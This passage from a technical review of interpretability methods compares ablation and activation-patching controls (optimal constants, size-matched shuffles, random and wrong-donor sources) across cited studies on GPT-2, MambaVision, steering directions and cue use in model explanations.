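Replacing the activation with zeros, its mean or its value on a random input removes the same information, namely whether the subject is singular. Losing that information can therefore account for at most 4 of the 404 points of harm from using zeros. The other 400 come from inserting an unrealistic value.

Li and Janson turn this comparison into a general method. They search for the constant $a^*$ that does the least harm when it replaces the component's output on every input from the task. The proof that no total ablation can do better is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average harm from inserting the constant $a$. A total ablation inserts a value $A$, possibly random, that does not depend on the input, so its average harm is $\mathbb{E}[g(A)]$, the average of $g$ over the values it might insert. By definition, $g(a^*)$ is no larger than any of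 the values in that average. Therefore

$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}[g(A)]$$

Both replacements remove all the component's information about the input, so any excess over $g(a^*)$ must be due to spoofing rather than lost information. The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the input. A minimally changed prompt supplies a different value for each input, so it could in principle do less harm than any constant.

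Li and Janson measured the excess for every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They defined harm as the divergence of the model's predictions from its normal ones.

| Replacement | Optimal constant's harm as a share of this replacement's harm, median component | Rank correlation with the counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
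| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for about 89 per cent of the harm from zeros, 82 per cent of the harm from resampling and 67 per cent of the harm from the mean. These are 2024 figures for one task in a model from 2019, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models, although the inequality holds for any model.

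Even the optimal constant may do some of its harm through spoofing, because every value a component can take may convey some information to the later layers. $g(a^*)$ is therefore an upper limit on the harm from deletion rather than a measurement of it. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent starting from the mean, so in practice it is only approximately optimal. The constant is also fitted to the task. If every prompt in a dataset had the answer "Mary", a constant could encode "Mary", and a head that supplied the name would appear to do nothing.

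Spoofing can provide evidence of mediation, and is a problem only when it does harm that nobody predicted. In the table, giving the head the output for the opposite number does more harm than giving it the mean or the output for a random input, but it reverses the score exactly as we would predict if the head carried number. When a patch inserts a known false fact and the output changes to match it, this is better evidence of mediation than a drop in performance.

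Li and Janson also ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant, instead of noise, in place of the subject's name. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas the highest peak with noise was 20.2 per cent. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. Noise therefore made the effect look less concentrated in this experiment, although Zhang and Nanda had found that it sharpened the peak for MLP layers.

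### When the replacement changes the conclusion

Many published results hold when the replacement is changed, despite differences of this size. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for grade-school maths problems. Zeroing them lowers performance by 40.6 per cent, and setting them to their means lowers it by 36.3 per cent. Zeroing five random heads lowers it by about 6 per cent. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed whole circuits in five models on six tasks, then repeated the experiments with mean activations and reached the same conclusions.

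Both papers remove parts that the model relies on heavily. When the true effect is that large, some additional spoofing makes little difference to the conclusion, but it matters more for components with small effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone, then checks how well the ranking identifies backup heads. The AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values matched to the head's usual mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which measures a head's effect while other heads are also removed, improved the AUC far more than changing the replacement did, scoring at least 0.941 with every replacement.

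The choice of replacement matters most when an experimenter keeps a small circuit and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zeros, means and resampling gave results within seven points of each other when they replaced the parts that a circuit-finding method had identified. But when those parts were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction stayed the same in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and only 3 per cent with resampling.

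Setting every activation outside a circuit to zero can inflate the circuit's score. Some components outside the circuit lower the predicted token's logit, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Zeroing them removes this effect, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model. A high score under zeroing is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is sufficient.

The choice of replacement can also change how circuits compare. Li and Janson compared Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit for the indirect-object task with circuits optimised by an algorithm. When they used means, resampling or counterfactual outputs as replacements, optimised circuits with fewer connections reduced performance 84 to 85 per cent less than the hand-made one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size reduced it only 29 per cent less. The hand-made circuit may therefore have been a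 better description than the earlier tests suggested, because much of the apparent damage may have come from the replacement values.

### States that no input produces

An activation that was natural in its original run can create an unnatural state when patched into another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* for patches that replace some of an activation's coordinates and keep the rest. Suppose all natural activations of some class lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, and two of them are at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle. With enough such patches, the same happens for any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

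A patch can still be valid if it moves an activation outside its natural range. Grant and colleagues call the move harmless if later layers are insensitive to its direction, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output under the patch.

They give a small example that can be worked through by hand. A network sorts inputs into classes A and B using three units, and it answers A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. A common kind of patch subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation, then adds the difference to a B activation to turn it into an A.

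| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch succeeds in both cases, but in case 1 only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss this difference. The last row, which follows from the same weights, shows the danger of replacing an activation with a mean. The average of two A activations gets a total of 0, so the network doesn't classify it as an A.

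Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such cases can be caught by measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. They built hidden pathways into four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, and switching a pathway off shows whether a given patch depended on it.

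On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying patches that succeeded through a planted pathway, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. These patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one.

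Their own test repeats the patched run while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test worked well (an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. It was unreliable when all the neurons' activations stayed within range and only their combination was unusual.

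In the original models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches relied on out-of-range neurons, and none of the successful patches that replaced the whole activation did. This is some reassurance about ordinary patching, but the test would have missed nearly all pathways made of unusual combinations. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, the test detected at most 2.6 per cent of the successes that depended on them.

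Searching for the best direction to patch made the problem worse. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes with directions found by gradient descent ran mainly through the planted pathways that push neurons out of range. Optimal constants are also found by gradient descent. Liu and Chen did not test them, but such a constant could in principle preserve performance through a pathway the model never normally uses.

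### Controls of equal size

Another approach keeps the replacement and measures how much harm any change of that size would do at the same site. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process patches of an image as a sequence, selecting what to retain at each step. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six of each in the part they studied. They tested all models on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes.

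Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ has the same effect as adding the perturbation $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia built a control for each block by shuffling the entries of $\Delta$ among its channels (the separate numbers that make up the vector). The shuffled perturbation enters at the same place and has exactly the same length, but its direction no longer has anything to do with what the block computed. In a second control, each entry stays in its channel and keeps its size, but a random half or so of the channels change sign. The content effect is then

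$$C = \text{accuracy with the control} - \text{accuracy with the real ablation}$$

in percentage points. A positive $C$ means that the real ablation does more harm than an arbitrary change of the same size.

They used ten different shuffles for each block, which turned out to be necessary. The first block of Swin-T, a comparison model, had a $C$ of +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten.

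In MambaVision-T, the real ablations and their controls did almost the same harm. An ordinary ablation could mislead by making block L2B4 look like the most important, since removing it lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than removing any other single block. Shuffled perturbations at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. Averaged over all 12 blocks, $C$ was −0.016 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well within the 0.10 points that Kousar and Zia had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

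The ablations mostly measured how fragile each position is. A perturbation about 19 per cent as large as the residual stream did 0.58 points of damage at one block and 0.08 at another. The attention positions were several times more sensitive than the Mamba positions, whatever the perturbation contained. In this architecture, the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

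A control that always matched the real ablation could not detect content effects, so Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two attention-only classifiers. DeiT-Small keeps the same resolution throughout, while Swin-T lowers it in stages, as MambaVision does. Both showed clear content effects. For example, removing the second attention layer of DeiT-Small caused a 9.7-point drop, compared with 5.4 points for that layer's controls.

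| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Average $C$ (points) | Blocks with a significant $C$ | Content share $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

The average $C$ is small even for DeiT-Small and Swin-T, because large positive effects in some blocks cancel large negative effects in others. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that content is irrelevant, and one has to look at each block.

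The last column changes the comparison. A block whose removal costs only 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point, so MambaVision's small effects may just reflect small damage. Kousar and Zia therefore calculate a content share,

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_n^2}}{\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of blocks, $d_b$ is the damage from removing block $b$, and $c_b^2$ is the square of that block's content effect, less an allowance for sampling noise (and never below 0). $R$ is 0 if the controls reproduce the damage exactly, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. On this scale MambaVision-T and Swin-T are about equal. MambaVision's blocks are not unusually empty of content. The model just copes unusually well with losing any one of them.

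Smaller shifts may not change accuracy, so Kousar and Zia also recorded the rank of the correct class among the 1,000. By that measure, the content share was 0.06 for MambaVision-T, 0.37 for Swin-T and 0.97 for DeiT-Small. Some difference between MambaVision-T and Swin-T therefore remains, but it depends on the measure.

### Whether the shuffled control is itself unnatural

Shuffling can itself do damage, because some channels normally hold much larger values than others, and a shuffle can move a large value into a channel whose values are always small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled perturbations caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with only 1.4 points for the real ablation. If something similar happened in MambaVision, the shuffled control could match the damage from real ablations by accident and hide a content effect.

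Kousar and Zia made several checks on MambaVision-T. A control that changed signs but kept every channel's magnitude gave nearly the same result, with an average $C$ of −0.005 points. They also resampled, replacing each block's output with its output on another image. Although this value is natural for the block, using it was never significantly milder than using the mean, and for seven blocks it was significantly worse. They had expected this, because two images' outputs typically differ by about $\sqrt{2}$ times one output's distance from the mean. Finally, they measured how concentrated the perturbations were. In the stage that contains L2B4, the attention blocks' outputs have a few dominant channels but the perturbations do not, so shuffling changes little there.

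The concentration check is the most convincing for L2B4. The sign-change control is weaker than it looks because about half of its channels are identical to those of the real ablation, which makes similar damage more likely. The resampling result shows that the damage from mean ablation is not due to the mean being unnatural. It can't show that content is irrelevant, because resampling also removes the block's information about the image.

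These checks don't explain DeiT-Small's first layer, which strongly influences the comparison. $R$ squares the content effects, so a large effect counts the same whether the control or the real ablation does more harm. Recalculating $R$ from the published per-layer results without the first layer lowers DeiT-Small's value from 0.91 to about 0.46, close to MambaVision-S's 0.42. The test still detects content in DeiT-Small, since the real ablation does significantly more harm than the control in five layers. But the claim that DeiT-Small has a far higher content share than all the MambaVision models is much less secure.

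### Removing several blocks at once

Removing the content of one block can have little effect on its own but a large effect when neighbouring blocks are removed too. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowers performance by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of their separate effects. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowers it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum.

A fair control is harder to find for a group of blocks than for one block, because the perturbations from different blocks may point in similar directions and add up in the residual stream. Shuffling each perturbation separately would destroy this alignment, so Kousar and Zia also applied the same shuffle to all the blocks in a stage, which preserves the angles between the perturbations.

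| Group removed from MambaVision-T | Real ablation | Separate shuffles | One shuffle per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six attention blocks | 20.6 points | 4.2 points | 7.8 points |
| Six Mamba blocks | 3.9 points | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

Alignment accounts for some of the damage, but the real ablation remains more than twice as harmful as the stricter control in both groups. The larger versions of MambaVision show the same pattern. The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks. Of the four that interacted most strongly, only L2B4 and the block after it caused significantly more joint harm than their aligned controls. So L2B4 appears to carry something the model uses, but the other attention blocks can largely make up for its loss.

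Language-model researchers have used related controls. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set containing the same number of heads and MLP blocks, which controls for how much of the model is missing but not for the size of the resulting change. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) controls for size by removing chosen features from a model's activations, then removing other features picked at random until their combined contribution has about the same length. This control uses directions the model itself produces, so it avoids much of the objection to shuffling.

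To test whether a head such as L9H9 in GPT-2 small carries a name, it is best to replace its output with its output on a prompt with other names. The experimenter can then compare the effect of this perturbation with the effects of ten shuffled versions of it, and of differences of equal length taken from prompts that share the names but differ in something else, such as the place or the object. If those changes lower the logit difference as much as the change of names does, the drop is not evidence that L9H9 carries a name.

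## Comparing clean, random and zero sources at the same site

Two hypothetical models both get arithmetic questions wrong when a friend's bad hint comes first. In each model, an experimenter copies the clean activation at one layer into the corrupted run, which restores the right answer on 60 per cent of the problems. The experimenter then patches random numbers into the same site on the same problems.

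| Source of the patch | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 60% | 60% |
| Random numbers | 60% | 5% |

The clean results alone can't distinguish the two models. Model A recovers as often with random numbers as with the clean activation, but to recover, Model B needs something that the clean activation has and random numbers lack.

Tai proves that no analysis of clean patches can solve this problem. Suppose a rule uses the exact clean recovery rate at every layer to decide whether the clean source beats the random one by more than some margin. Models A and B can have identical clean rates at every layer, so the rule returns the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. A randomized rule is still wrong at least half the time on one of the two. A sharp peak at a plausible layer doesn't help, because it is a feature of those same rates. The experimenter has to patch from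 at least one other source.

### The source contrasts

Let $p_s$ be the share of problems on which a patch from source $s$ restores the right answer. The source contrast is

$$D_s = p_{\text{clean}} - p_s$$

$D_{\text{random}}$ is 0 in model A and 55 percentage points in model B. The layer, token positions, problems and scoring must be the same for both sources, or the contrast will also reflect those differences. If the score is a logit difference, average scores replace the rates.

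Each control source lacks something different, so each contrast answers a different question:

| Control source | What it shares with the clean activation | What a large contrast suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Its size, and sometimes more | Recovery needs more than an activation of that size |
| Zeros | Nothing | Recovery needs some activation at the site |
| Another layer of the same clean run | This problem's content, as it stands at another depth | Recovery depends on how this layer represents the content |
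| The same layer of a clean run on another input | Whatever clean runs have in common | Recovery needs content specific to this problem |

These controls can't replace one another. Tai shows that the recovery rates for any three of the clean, random, zero and other-layer sources don't determine the fourth, which can still vary over a range. A large clean-minus-zero contrast therefore doesn't show whether random numbers would have worked as well as the clean activation.

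### What each pattern allows

The recovery rates below are invented, and the readings assume that the differences are larger than chance would produce.

| Clean | Other input | Random | Zero | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Recovery depends on content specific to this problem, which favours mediation |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Overwriting the corrupted activation is enough, and nothing shows that the clean content matters |
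| 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | Overwriting is again enough, but zeros also do damage |
| 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% | Recovery needs a realistic activation, or content that all clean runs share, but not this problem's answer |
| 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | Some of the recovery needs this problem's content and some does not |
| 60% | 5% | 60% | 60% | Overwriting is enough, but the other input's content interferes, perhaps because the site can carry an answer |
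| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Patching this site alone does not restore the answer |

If a clean source beats zero by 40 points, that is not strong evidence for the clean content when a random source beats zero by the same amount. When the patch replaces the whole residual stream at a token, zeros leave only what later components add. Normalisation then scales up the next component's output, however small, to the size of a normal stream. Random numbers of ordinary size avoid this problem without carrying any information about the question.

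A site does not necessarily mediate the answer just because clean and other-input activations both restore it and random ones fail. Suppose the other input is a problem whose answer is 82, and its activation restores 55. That activation is unlikely to have supplied 55. It may instead carry something common to all clean runs, such as the absence of a hint to copy, or it may just be a kind of activation that later layers can handle. An activation from a corrupted run on another problem helps to separate these explanations, because it is just as realistic but comes from a run with a hint. If it also restores the answer, being realistic was enough, and if it fails, the shared clean content probably matters.

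Activations from another layer need similar care because neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold much the same content. If patching in the next layer's activations has nearly the same effect as patching in the clean ones, that is weak evidence that the clean content is irrelevant.

### When random numbers restore the answer

Dropping the site as a failed experiment in model A would discard a finding. If replacing the corrupted activation with random numbers restores the answer, the corrupted activation at that site was helping to cause the error, even though nothing shows that the clean activation's content corrects it.

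In the notation used earlier, with $R$ for the random activation, the gain from a restoring patch splits exactly into two parts:

$$Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') = \underbrace{Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', R)}_{\text{source contrast}} + \underbrace{Y(a', R) - Y(a')}_{\text{effect of overwriting}}$$

If the corrupted run never gets these problems right, overwriting accounts for all 60 of model A's points but only 5 of model B's, with the other 55 coming from the source contrast. The accuracy of this split depends on the random source, because any damage the random numbers do inflates the source contrast.

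Random numbers cannot supply the sum, so Model A's result also implies that the corrupted run could still compute it elsewhere. This argument works well for sums, where a guess is rarely right, but badly for questions with four options, because a patch that reduces the model to guessing will get a quarter of the answers right. It also requires knowing how often the model recovers without any patch. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) found that a small model sampled again on the same prompts answered correctly 10.4 per cent of the time.

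Putting random numbers into a corrupted run is in effect a removing patch aimed at the error, so the result could again reflect either mediation or disruption. The site may carry the friend's 65, or the error may depend on a fragile computation that almost any disturbance would break. To find out which, the experimenter can patch in the activation from a run where the friend says 72. If the model now answers 72, the site carries the number in the hint. If the model goes back to 55, as it does with random numbers, the case that the site carries the number is much weaker.

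### Building the random source

A random activation should resemble the clean one in everything except the content under test, but no construction manages this completely.

| Property matched | How to draw the numbers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Draw each entry from a normal distribution with the clean activation's standard deviation | Which entries are large |
| Length | Draw a random direction and scale it to the clean activation's length | Whether real activations ever vary in that direction |
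| Covariance | Draw from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations at the site | How far the patch moves the corrupted activation |
| Size of the change | Add to the corrupted activation a random vector as long as the clean-minus-corrupted difference | Most of the corrupted activation stays in place |

Tai matches the standard deviation of the random noise to that of the whole activation vector. This can go wrong when a few entries are much larger than the rest, as in models with massive activations. If one entry out of 4,096 is 1,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the whole vector is about 16. Noise with that standard deviation makes almost every entry about 16 times its normal size.

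A random vector with the same length as the clean activation can still change the corrupted activation much more than the clean patch does. Suppose the clean and corrupted activations both have length 10 and their cosine similarity is 0.98. They are then only 2 units apart. A random vector of length 10 is almost perpendicular to both, so it is about 14 units from the corrupted activation, and patching it in makes a change seven times as large as the clean patch does.

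Matching the size of the change corrects this, but a random step of length 2 would barely change the friend's 65. Replacing the whole activation tests whether the answer returns once the corrupted content is gone, while the step of length 2 tests whether any small change would also have restored it. I would run both controls for a restoring patch.

*RouteVerify* (2026) and *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) both use steps of matched size. The latter drew 32 random vectors for every real one and rejected the whole comparison if the lengths differed at all in 16-bit precision.

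Several draws are necessary because one random direction can affect the outcome. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a single random direction that lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The directions under test had much larger effects, but the size of the random effect would have been hard to guess in advance.

Length is also a poor measure of how much a change disturbs a model, because the model responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, studied this in steering, where researchers add a fixed direction to a model's activations instead of replacing them. For a small push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$, the disturbance is approximately

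$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2} c^2 \, v^\top F v$$

where $\kappa$ is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the push, and $F$ (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

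They tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, built by averaging the differences between the activations for paired answers. Its average effect was 4.23 on their scale. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

| Control direction | 95th percentile of its effect | Draws that beat the real direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
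|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Same recipe, with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

Fully random directions are the easiest baseline to outperform, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the model uses.

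Randomising the signs is much stricter, but the resulting vector can still lie close to the real direction. The differences should mostly cancel when averaged, leaving a short vector that has to be scaled up. If the pairs differ mainly along one line, this leftover vector will often lie along the same line. All four draws that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they contained much of what they were supposed to lack. Using more pairs doesn't reliably help, because the part along the real direction and the rest of the leftover vector shrink at the same rate. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the result, which takes almost no extra work.

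Some steering directions outperform strict controls. Raj (2026) reports in *How Far Can You Steer?* that directions for seven behaviours in four models substantially outperformed random directions of the same length, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions matched for their effect on unrelated predictions.

### Outcomes that noise cannot easily imitate

Patching in random numbers may restore the correct answer, but it is much less likely to produce the answer from the donor, the run that supplies the activation. Suppose the correct answer is 55 and the hint is 65. If a patch from a problem whose answer is 82 makes the model answer 82, random damage is an unlikely explanation.

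*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses a version in which even copying the donor's answer would not produce the expected answer. Each prompt contains a table that assigns letters to four languages, followed by a passage, and the model has to give the letter for the passage's language. Suppose the table lists Finnish as W, Japanese as K, Swedish as V and Turkish as Z, and the passage is in Japanese. The donor prompt has a Swedish passage and a different table. If the patch transfers the language, the model should answer V, which appears nowhere in the donor prompt. The model can only produce V by looking up Swedish in the table in its own prompt after the patch.

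Noise can still produce V by chance, since there are only four options. A model that is guessing outputs V a quarter of the time, while the unpatched model almost never does. Comparing the patched run with the unpatched one would therefore credit a purely destructive patch with about 25 points. Mazaheri made this comparison in one run and got six false positives. The corrected score subtracts the average rate of the other two wrong letters, W and Z, from the rate of V, so guessing scores zero on average. Damaged models don't guess perfectly evenly, which left an error of up to about 1.5 points in either direction for the prompt pairs Mazaheri checked.

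In a 64-layer model, the corrected score was 11 points at layer 36 and between 23 and 40 points at layers 39 to 45. With a patch at layer 48, the model gave the right letter on 19 per cent of problems, compared with 92 per cent without a patch. Mazaheri does not interpret the results from the deeper layers, because a patch that late may replace most of the remaining computation.

The same test works on inputs as well as activations. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) changed values in a table given to a model, worked out which answer the changed table implied, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

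Automatic scoring can produce false successes in other ways. For example, *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) patched an image generator to turn a blue car red. A plain red picture would pass a colour check, so the patch counts as a success only if the result also looks enough like the original image. Donors that differed in some other attribute almost never changed the colour.

Some outcomes are so specific that a random control is unlikely to produce them. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how a 70-billion-parameter model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. They added the difference between two levels of expertise at one layer, then used a probe to measure how much of it reached the last layer they sampled. Hardly any did when they added it at layer 8 (a normalised effect of 0.01), but most did when they added it at layer 36 (0.86). Random vectors of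 the same length showed no comparable rise. However, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction the probe measures, so it would probably have had little effect whether or not the model uses expertise. A difference in some other real attribute, such as the topic of conversation, would have been a stricter control.

### Wrong donors

Wrong donors are real activations from the same site that carry the wrong content, so they avoid the main weakness of random numbers. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used prompts that override a word's usual meaning. Patches from the same item recovered nearly all of the effect or more, while patches from other items had a negative average recovery. The same-item patch also beat the best of 50 random reassignments of donors in every model. The size of the gap between same-item and other-item patches calls for caution, because the negative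 average means that some of the gap comes from harm done by the wrong content.

How much the donor should differ from the original prompt depends on the claim being tested. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used donors that followed the same rule as the original prompt but with different tokens. Any recovery that remains with these donors must come from something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens, perhaps the rule itself. Testing whether a site carries the rule would require a donor with a different rule. RouteVerify takes its donors from other problems but tries to match the type and position of the error, so that fewer irrelevant differences remain.

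Akarlar sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same prompts and patched activations into runs that had given false answers. The experiment compared a wrong donor with a same-condition donor, which comes from another run that also gave a false answer.

| Source | Runs that became correct | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run on the same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| Correct run on a different prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
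| Another false run on the same prompt | 12.5% | 24 |
| No patch, sampled again | 10.4% | 48 |

If the matched rate is right, neither an arbitrary change nor an activation from just any correct run explains the recovery. But the evidence is weak. The difference from the other-prompt donor has a p-value of 0.056, and the matched rate of 33.3 per cent was the best result among 28 layers. Akarlar gives that rate for layer 24 in one place and layer 20 in another. The controls are from layer 20, where the matched rate was 29.2 per cent in one other sweep and 12.5 per cent in another. Both control donors also had a rate of 12.5 per cent.

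Results can also depend on which donors are paired with which targets. On an object-tracking task, Mazaheri tested 42 components under four random pairings and found 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant effects. Only 14 were significant in all four. Most of the unstable results came from individual attention heads with very small effects, so a claim about a single head needs evidence from more than one pairing.

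### Does an explanation use the cue behind the answer?

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used controls like these to study how models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Between 0.4 and 6.4 per cent of their explanations mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the cue anyway.

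Each patching test compares a cue naming option X with an otherwise identical cue naming another wrong option, X′. The model has to explain answer X in both cases. The score measures how far an intervention shifts the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation, where 1 is the shift from changing the cue itself.

One test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. With a donor whose cue named X, the score moved by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. That looks like evidence that the explanation uses the cue. But with a donor whose cue named X′, it moved by 0.189. Eftekharizadeh splits such a pair of results into a generic part $G$, which does not depend on the cue, and a specific part $C$, which does:

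$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2} = 0.1915 \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2} = -0.0025$$

Nearly all of the effect was generic and came from an alignment mistake. The patch had put activations from the cue's words onto words of the question. Eftekharizadeh corrected this by using a neutral sentence of the same length. The specific part was then −0.0009 (95% interval −0.020 to 0.011), and the generic part also became indistinguishable from zero.

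A sham donor, in which the expert recommended a nonexistent option, still had a generic effect of −0.053 but a specific effect of only 0.001. These results come from 40 questions, and the intervals are wide enough to include a specific effect of about 2 per cent of the full change.

Another test ranked the components of the explanation run by their effect. The top 24 of 476 recovered 2.42 times as much as random components of the same types from the same layers. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

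The main test was a search for directions in the activations that identify which option the cue names. These directions accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between paired runs on questions not used to find them. Erasing the activation's component along one such direction in Llama-3.2-3B moved the score by 0.0028 (interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This was the largest effect of any cue direction in the study, but only about 0.3 per cent of the effect of changing the cue.

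In all three repetitions, the fitted directions had a clearly larger effect than random directions with the same covariance as real activations. Someone who had used only that control would have reported a specific effect. Eftekharizadeh also ran the whole fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, and the resulting directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. This failed the criterion, fixed in advance, that the upper end of the interval on this share be below 50 per cent.

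The warning about randomised signs may also apply here. Scrambled-label directions can stay partly aligned with the real one, and alignment of either sign would reproduce some of the effect, because erasing along a direction also erases along its opposite. If the cosines were spread as widely as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a scrambled direction would still remove about a third of the real component on average. The real direction also clearly beat the scrambled ones in two of the three repetitions. The result therefore shows that most of the measured effect could have arisen without the correct labels, but not that the model ignores the cue.

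Eftekharizadeh also checked the size of each edit. Every direction had length 1, but erasing a direction removes whatever part of the activation lies along it, so the edits can differ in size. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled directions produced edits 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so that comparison was fair. The covariance-matched directions produced edits about 1.9 times as large as the real ones and still did not reproduce the effect.

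| Model | Largest clear effect of the cue direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | There was no effect for the controls to explain |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0001, from replacing the component | The effect was tiny, and the edits differed in size |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028, from erasing the component | Scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0005, from replacing the component | The effect met the criterion, but the edits differed in size |

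Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added after the other three models, was the only one to pass. The intervention replaced the component along the cue direction with its value from the run whose cue named X′. Its effects exceeded those of both controls in every repetition, but the real edits were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched ones. Some imbalance is inherent in this kind of replacement, because the real direction is fitted to the difference between the two runs and so captures more of it than most other directions would. Scaling the control edits to the same size would remove the imbalance, but Eftekharizadeh leaves that for another study.

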